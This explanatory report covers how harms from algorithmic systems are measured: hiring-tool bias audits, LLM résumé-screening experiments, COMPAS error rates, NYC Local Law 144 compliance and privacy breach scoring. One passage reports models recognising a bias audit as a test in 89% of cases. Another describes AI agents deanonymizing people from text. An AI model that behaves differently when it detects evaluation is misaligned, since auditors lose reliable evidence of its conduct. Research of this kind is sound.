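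Testing hundreds of positions raises the problem of false alarms. At the 5% level, about one test in 20 comes out significant even if nothing is wrong, so 772 tests could produce dozens. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which works on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool treated the groups alike. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

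p-value ≤ (its rank ÷ number of tests) × 5%

Every result up to that rank counts as significant. In 772 tests, for example, the hundredth-smallest p-value would have to be 0.65% or less. The aim is to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the positions flagged, on average.

The correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82 (10.62%). Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure may be as relevant to enforcement, since an agency can choose to investigate a single employer.

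A bigger weakness is that 59.83% of applicants have no race on record. The researchers did not guess it, and they left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect their totals to be too low as a result, which is probably right for the number of people affected. It is harder to say whether the missing data raises or lowers the 10.62%, because applicants who state their race may score differently from those who don't, and the untested positions could be better or worse than the tested ones.

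Adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. Investigators would then ask whether the tool serves a real business need and whether a less discriminatory one would work as well. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on either question.

### People rejected everywhere

Group comparisons don't show whether the same person is rejected every time. Among people who applied to four positions that pymetrics screened, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Positions rejected 41.8% of their applicants on average. If all four had rejected people at that rate and their decisions had been unrelated, about 3% (0.418⁴) of these applicants would have been rejected by all four. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate and found that, at every number of applications, more people were rejected from every position than would be expected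 by chance. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 20 people, received no recommendation.

Part of the explanation is that Pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against the same person many times. It also used 42 of its models for more than one company, and an applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score both times.

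Some applicants who were rejected everywhere may have been weak candidates whom independent employers would also have turned down. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, rejection by every employer was about as common as chance predicts. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so there were hardly any weak candidates to reject everywhere. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of shared software from the effect of ability, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that they had no measure of applicant quality.

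Their simulation is more useful to an applicant. They ran 939 people through 495 pymetrics models, and every person was recommended by at least 52 of them. When the simulation limited people to jobs related to those they had actually applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

### Testing language models with invented applicants

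Pymetrics handed over its records, which few vendors do. An auditor without records can instead run an experiment, giving the system pairs of applications that are identical except for a cue to race or sex. A consistent difference in how the system treats the two applications must therefore come from the cue. Economists have long tested human employers this way.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models this way. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US, 24,024 pairs in all. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether that candidate should get a phone interview.

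Only pairs that the model split tell the auditor anything. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The z-test assumes two separate groups of applicants, so for pairs Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this was not luck.

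None of the 13 later models favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points. Two more slightly favoured Black names, but the gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for 14 tests, and four showed no reliable gap. On sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but that claim relies on a single model from 2023 to represent the earlier generation, so it is much less certain than the finding that recent models don't share GPT-3.5's bias on this task.

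All but one of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5 advanced about 92% of White-named and 90% of Black-named candidates, a ratio of 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which by the reported averages advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79. A difference can therefore be highly significant statistically and still be well above the legal threshold of 0.8. But across a million applicants with each kind of name, GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points would mean about 21,000 fewer interviews for Black-named applicants.

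Results also depend on how the auditor questions the model. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. The models rated each application, accepted or refused it, and ranked candidates in groups of four. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a racial gap after correction. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

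A finding of no bias is informative only if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect the smallest ones. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, or more.

When four candidates were identical apart from their names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But the ties make this kind of test worthless as evidence, so Vohra and Ravikiran took their ranking results from bundles in which the candidates' qualifications also varied.

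The same model can favour opposite groups in different tasks. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men, by 1.85 points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had it estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and in one setting its estimates for the male versions were $899 higher on average. All five models in that study, most of them now old, gave men higher estimates, by about 1% to 3%. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers described men as "technical" and women as "understanding", as real references often do. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

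An audit's result can depend on whether it signals race through names or another cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with requests for health, salary and legal advice, signalling race through names, dialect, past conversations or an outright statement. For some tasks, the choice of cue changed which group received the more favourable responses. Removing names does not eliminate bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models ranked eight groups in a broadly similar order when subtle social and cultural hints were the only signs of group membership in anonymised résumés.

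An employer can't rely on a published audit of the underlying model to learn whether its own screening tool discriminates. It has to test the tool using the employer's own instructions and task, with the kind of résumés the employer receives.

### Comparing errors instead of selections

An impact ratio does not measure whether the decisions were right. An auditor who can find out what happened afterwards can compare mistakes across groups, but two reasonable definitions of fairness can contradict each other in that comparison.

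The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black people as medium or high risk, but only about 23% of white people. This share is the false positive rate (FPR). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered, also with correct figures, that the ratings meant much the same for both races, since about six in ten of those rated medium or high risk in each group did reoffend, a share called the positive predictive value (PPV).

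The two measures are tied together by a third, the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and by the base rate p, the share of the group that reoffends. The link takes three steps:

1. The tool flags 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. With a PPV of 0.6, that is two false flags for every three correct ones.
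3. Multiplying these gives the false flags as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, turns this into the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates can't be equal. For example, two invented groups of 3,000 people both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35.

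| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 (50%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Reoffend and flagged | 975 | 780 |
| All flagged | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 650 | 520 |
| Don't reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who don't reoffend are 50% more likely to be flagged if they belong to group A than if they belong to group B. The gap was wider in Broward County because COMPAS also missed a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended.

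To lower group A's false positive rate to 29%, the tool's makers would have to change either the group's PPV or the share of its reoffenders the tool misses. If the PPV stays at 0.6, the tool would miss 57% of group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. If the share missed stays at 35%, 69% of flags would have to be correct in group A but only 60% in group B, so a judge would have to read the same flag differently depending on race. The conflict goes away only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

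Considering the harm at stake can help auditors choose between the criteria, since mathematics alone can't settle the choice. When a false flag may keep someone in jail, the false positive rate comes closest to measuring how many people are hurt. The false negative rate matters more when a flag brings an offer of help, because a missed case is then usually worse than a false alarm. A statement that a tool "passed a bias audit" means little unless the auditor names the criterion.

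### Predicting the wrong thing

All these error rates are calculated as if the recorded outcome were the truth. COMPAS was supposed to predict reoffending, but the records ProPublica used show arrests and charges. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have a higher recorded base rate for the same behaviour, which will distort every figure in the table above.

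*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

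Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one has trouble getting appointments. That patient's care cost $7,000 last year, while the other's cost $10,000. An algorithm that predicts each patient's costs will stay the same next year gives the first patient a lower score. If the predictions turn out to be correct, an auditor who compares them with actual costs will find no error for either patient.

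Selection rates would not have revealed the bias in Obermeyer's study. Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study but 17.7% of those selected, so under the four-fifths rule the algorithm would have appeared to discriminate against white patients. The researchers found the bias because they had records of patients' illnesses as well as their bills, and could compare how sick Black and white patients with the same score were.

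Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to name the stand-ins a system uses and explain why they represent the real goal. This matters as much for hiring tools as for health systems. The pymetrics models learned to recognise people who played like a company's current employees, not necessarily people who would do the job well. If a company had hired badly or unfairly, a model could match that target perfectly and continue the same pattern. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no independent measure of who would have been good at the work.

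## What have legally required bias audits found?

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish yearly figures on how their tools treat each sex and race. Most of the published impact ratios are above 0.8. But few employers have published anything, and the audits leave out so much that they rarely show whether a particular employer's tool discriminates.

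### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. To be covered, the software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this test. For example, the law applies to an employer that gives the software's score half the weight and splits the rest between an interview and a writing test. Another employer using the same software needs no audit if it gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%.

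An employer covered by the law must have an audit less than a year old, post a summary of it on its website, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the auditor may not guess a person's sex or race. The audit does not cover age, disability or whether the tool picks good workers.

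The law sets no passing mark and requires no test of statistical significance. The city's guidance says it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can therefore publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

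### Scores and the median

Some tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose a cut-off. To audit these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share. The city's rule includes an example of a hypothetical employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit".

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Impact ratio |
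|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 8 | 62.5% | 0.97 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 16 | 62.5% | 0.97 |
| Black | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Two or more races | 20 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |

Four of the seven groups have impact ratios below 0.8, but with so few applicants, luck could explain most of these low ratios. In a z-test against the Hispanic group, only the gap for White applicants is significant (z of about 2.2), which the legally required summary would not show.

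The median has another weakness. It compares the groups as if the employer advanced half of all applicants, but many employers advance far fewer. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Local Law 144* with invented and real scores. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves with an average of 50, and the standard deviation is 6 in the first group and 14 in the second. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer's cut-off is 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second advance, and the ratio is 0.20.

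The real data came from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and used a cut-off of 50 points out of 100. Filippi and colleagues compared the median rule with this cut-off for each model, once by sex and once by ethnicity. The two methods disagreed about whether a group's ratio fell below 0.8 in four of the 20 comparisons. In three of them, the ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median. For one model, the ratio for applicants of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In another of the three, the difference was trivial (0.800 against 0.786). In the fourth, the ratio for Asian applicants was 0.799 at the median and 0.91 at the cut-off.

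On this evidence, the median rule is unreliable but not always too lenient. It still improved on the city's first draft, which compared average scores and detected even less. Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off. Where an employer has a fixed cut-off, they recommend using that, because it is easier to explain and closer to what happens to applicants.

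### Few employers published audits

For the paper *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or may have done an audit without publishing the results. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

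Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiff. Employers with the worst results have the most to lose by publishing, so published audits probably show better results than unpublished ones.

### What 116 audits contained

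For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. The law requires a new audit every year, but they found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that *Null Compliance* reports, that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because each full audit contains 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations. If 4% of ratios were below 0.8 and were scattered at random across audits, about 61% of full audits would contain at least one. Many of these groups are also tiny. In another of the city's invented examples, the tool selects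 seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90.

The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the racial or combined comparisons with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was below four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

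Missing data is a bigger problem than the low ratios. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

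The city's invented example shows how much people of unknown race or sex could change an impact ratio. In it, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, the group with the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Another 250 people are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

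Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that those limits are extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, about 38 of them would be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.77. Of the published ratios for which the researchers could calculate limits, 70% had a lower limit below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one.

Auditors could narrow these limits without learning anyone's race by reporting how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which the law doesn't require. If the tool selected 120 of the 250, at most 130 could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio in the example would rise from 0.51 to 0.63.

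Even complete data may not describe the employer that publishes it. An employer can rely on an audit that combines data from many companies, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The pymetrics study found that pooling jobs this way can hide large disparities in individual positions. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, for tools made by the vendor HireVue. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from a given employer.

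Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. Some generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will differ little between large groups regardless of the tool, so these audits provide no evidence about it.

The audits also contained errors. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because the most selected group's rate is always the denominator. One vendor still announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

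### Who chooses the auditor

The rule bars people from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, sell or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. The city doesn't license auditors or keep an approved list.

An auditor who reports bad results may lose next year's contract. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the 44 reports, and almost all the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could match to an earlier one came from the same auditor as before. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, because clients with poor results may have dropped the tool or not published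 the audit. But a company can shop around for a favourable opinion without outsiders knowing.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

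Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of these problems concerned the auditor's independence, and others the data, the methods or how the company had posted its results. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither count includes an employer that should have published one and didn't.

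The department relies mainly on complaints, and state auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The first claim is weak, because a department that rarely looks for violations and doesn't receive most complaints will have little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and make its reviews more thorough. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential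 violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, expect firmer enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it.

New York City's bias audit requirements have not changed. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still directs employers to the original law and rule, and the department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no planned changes on hiring tools up to June 2027. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's employees but does not change private employers' duties.

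The department itself is changing faster. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The alert focuses more on pricing and subscriptions than on hiring.

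### The case for the law

Supporters of the law can point out that almost none of these figures would be public without it. In its comment on the draft rule, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society stressed that employers must account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers". Tests with invented applicants can't show this. Because the audits share a common measure, Gerchick and colleagues could also combine 116 of them, from 11 auditors, into one dataset and find their faults.

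The law may also put pressure on vendors, although it places no duty on them. Employers in the city need an audit before they can use a covered tool, and many will ask the vendor for one. A vendor whose audit showed a ratio of 0.6 would probably find it harder to sell its software, but nobody has shown that this has happened. *Null Compliance* concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor.

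The benefit to applicants is smaller. They learn from a notice that an employer uses a tool. They can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one, so for many the only real choice is whether to apply.

Several of the faults would be fairly easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format and measures that reflect the cut-offs employers actually use. They also propose making employers register before using a tool, so that the city could check whether each employer had an audit. A duty to act on bad results would be a larger step and would need a significance test as well as a ratio.

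### Getting evidence through a lawsuit

A court can order a company to disclose what Local Law 144 lets it keep private. The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in 2023 by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

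In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. A New York audit could not have supported that claim because it doesn't cover age.

Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. That figure indicates the possible scale of the case, but not how many of the rejections an AI feature influenced. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to provide a list of customers that had switched on the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. The students in New York had no such list, which would have let them distinguish employers with no tool from those that had one and published nothing.

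These orders are not findings that the software discriminates. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the case was still testing vendors' liability in October 2026, including whether they can face discrimination claims under state law. A second suit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether applicant scores fall under the federal law on consumer reports, which gives people the right to see and dispute reports about themselves. If that claim succeeds, applicants could check their own scores without suing for discrimination. But either case could settle before any selection rates become public.

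## How is the harm of a privacy violation measured?

Someone whose conversations with a chatbot leak may never hear about it, whereas a rejected job applicant at least learns of the rejection. Even an investigator who knows of the leak often can't tell what harm it did. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and may wait years before using the copy. By then the victim can't tell which of several leaks it came from. Sometimes the harm is to a person's dignity. If a stranger reads someone's messages about an illness and does nothing more, most people would say the stranger has wronged the writer, but there is no lost money or injury to measure.

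After a security failure, assessors usually estimate how the exposed data could harm people. When a system leaks nothing and works as intended, they start from a harm someone has suffered and trace it back to the data.

### Kinds of privacy harm

American law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove sorted privacy harms into seven types in their 2022 article *Privacy Harms*. Most of the examples below come from *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (Veitch, Shem and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents in the news.

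| Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical | A teenager dies by suicide after blackmail over explicit images |
| Economic | An insurer raises a driver's premium because of data from a phone app |
| Reputational | Somebody publishes a person's private details to shame them |
| Psychological | A stalker follows someone with a GPS tracker |
| Autonomy | Patients avoid medical care because they fear for their privacy |
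| Discrimination | Software singles out people who share a trait and treats them worse |
| Relationship | A patient stops confiding in a doctor who passed on a secret |

One violation can cause several of the seven types of harm at once. In 2021 a media organisation bought app data from a broker and matched it to the phone of a priest in Wisconsin. It worked out that he used the dating app Grindr and had visited gay bars. He resigned, and he also lost his privacy and probably some friends. An assessor can use the seven types as a checklist, but not to decide which of his losses was the worst or how his case compares with a stolen credit card.

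### A formula for data breaches

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, worked with the Greek and German data protection authorities on a way to score breaches. The result, ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), is a working document that predates the EU's current privacy law. The European Data Protection Board, on which the national privacy regulators sit, still refers companies to it in its guidelines on breach notification. The formula is

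severity = data context × ease of identification + circumstances of the breach

The data context score runs from 1 to 4. Simple data such as contact details starts at 1, behavioural data such as location at 2, financial data at 3, and sensitive data such as health, politics or sexual life at 4. The assessor then adjusts the score for what the data reveals in its setting. A list of names and telephone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 2 from a seller of luxury cars, and 3 from a pharmacy for people with diabetes. If the people on the list work undercover for the police, it scores 4. More data about each person also raises the score, so a year of someone's call records scores higher than a week's.

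Ease of identification is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A full name that many people in the country share scores 0.25, while a name with a date of birth and an email address scores 1.

The assessor adds points for the circumstances of the violation. The score rises by 0.25 if the data reached a known set of recipients, or by 0.5 if it reached an unknown number. Altered data and unrecoverable data can each add as much as 0.5, and malicious intent adds 0.5.

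| Score | Level | What people may face |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Low | A few inconveniences |
| 2 to below 3 | Medium | Extra costs, stress, minor ailments |
| 3 to below 4 | High | Loss of a job, stolen money, worse health |
| 4 or more | Very high | Possibly irreversible harm, including lasting illness or death |

If a company accidentally leaves chatbot logs about users' depression on an open website, the data context score is 4 because the logs contain health data. The unknown number of recipients adds 0.5. The rest of the score depends on how easily a reader could tell who wrote the messages.

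| What the logs reveal about the writer | Ease of identification | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A code that leads nowhere without the company's own records | 0.25 | 4 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5, low |
| A full name that few people in the country share | 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, medium |
| A full name that is rare in a known small city | 0.75 | 4 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 3.5, high |
| A full name, date of birth and email address | 1 | 4 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, very high |

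For sensitive data, each step up in identification raises the breach by one level. For an ordinary customer list on the same website, identification does not change the level, because even a full set of identifiers gives only 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Like the severity levels for AI incidents, these scores only put breaches in order, and ENISA warns against using them outside the formula.

### One victim or 25 million

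Under ENISA's method, assessors flag a breach that affects more than 100 people, but the number of victims does not change the score. The flag is the same whether the breach affects 101 people or a whole country.

A security researcher found an AI chat app's database open to outsiders, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The researcher said the database held 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, some of whom had asked how to kill themselves. Such a message scores 4.5 if it identifies its writer, regardless of how many other users the app has.

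The severity scale that experts used in the Delphi study has the opposite weakness, because its privacy ratings depend mostly on how many people are affected. The app's leak could reach level 4 out of 5, while the leak of one named person's entire therapy history would rate level 2, "minor". ENISA's score suits a company deciding whether to warn somebody. A regulator choosing which of two leaks to investigate first also needs the number of people affected, and would do better to look at the two figures side by side than to combine them.

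### Can a reader work out who wrote the logs?

The low score for coded logs is based on the assumption that almost nobody can identify the writers. In 2013, identifying them usually took a skilled investigator and a lot of time. Language models have changed this. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, whose identities they already knew, and had an AI agent try to name them. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

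The researchers acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most. All of them had linked their forum account to their LinkedIn page, so they had no reason to be careful about what they revealed. In a test on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine correctly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

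Success rates are much lower on material not selected for being easy. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through the full collection of 1,250 interviews that included the scientists' interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true figure could be higher, since nobody outside the company that ran the interviews has a list of participants. Wen and Li therefore also built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had promoted themselves online. The best models identified 47–48% of those people.

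Companies often delete names before they share text, but models can still identify people without them. Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of artificial interviews in which models had already identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

None of this material consists of chatbot logs, which are usually shorter. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real logs to test whether a chatbot company could link an anonymous conversation to a customer whose earlier chats it already held. The typical conversation contained about 50 words from the user. For general chats, the company could link at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for up to about 10% of such customers. For programmers who used coding assistants, the figure was 50–75%, but that test covered only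 about 30 people. Software that rewrites messages to disguise their author made almost no difference.

To reach those rates, Pham and colleagues allowed the system to wrongly match up to 10% of the people who had no earlier chats on file. Suppose 1,000 known customers and 1,000 strangers use the service anonymously. At these rates, the company would correctly link about 100 customers and attribute about 100 strangers' conversations to customers who didn't write them. A wrong match can hurt someone who never wrote the message, much as Angela Lipps went to jail for another woman's thefts.

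Old leaks become riskier as tools for identifying people improve, and the people affected cannot take the data back. In 2006 the internet company AOL released users' search histories with numbers in place of names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 of those histories and could corroborate the names it proposed for ten of them. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four rate does not apply to AOL users in general.

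The formula can account for this, because ENISA told assessors in 2013 to consider every means that somebody could reasonably be expected to use to identify a person, including internet searches and cross-matching with other sources. The habit of scoring text at 0.25 because it carries a code instead of a name is out of date. A single question about headaches probably still deserves 0.25, but months of conversation about someone's job, town and family deserve a higher score.

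A single severity score also describes a mixed collection poorly. Suppose 10,000 coded logs about depression leak and 3.4% of the writers are identifiable. This rate is only illustrative, because it comes from interviews about work. The severity would be up to 4.5 for about 340 people and 1.5 for the other 9,660. ENISA has assessors use the highest identification score that applies, so they would rate the whole breach "very high". This rule is sensible for deciding whether to send warnings, but it would put almost every large leak of text in the top level. Reporting the two groups separately would give a regulator more information.

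### The 302.ai exposure

In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, which sells access to other companies' models, had left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible cloud storage. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), images, video and audio made up about 98% of the data by size. The exposed data also included more than 144,000 chat logs (less than 1% of the files) and over 26,000 compressed archives of conversation data.

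Some of the logs contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Others came from a customer support chatbot that a sex doll manufacturer ran through 302.ai. The manufacturer's customers may never have heard of the company that stored their messages.

The formula gives very different results for different logs:

- If a support log reveals a customer's sexual life and contains enough details to identify them directly, it scores 4 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, very high. Cybernews did not establish that any log did both.
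- If a user asked for help with a spreadsheet and gave an email address that contains their name, the log scores 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, low.

Assessors could disagree about the 0.5. ENISA adds it when a badly configured website makes data public, but adds nothing when someone loses a laptop and there is no sign that anybody has used the data. The 302.ai case resembles both. Cybernews found no evidence that anyone malicious had opened or downloaded the files, and the data went offline after Cybernews researchers contacted the company.

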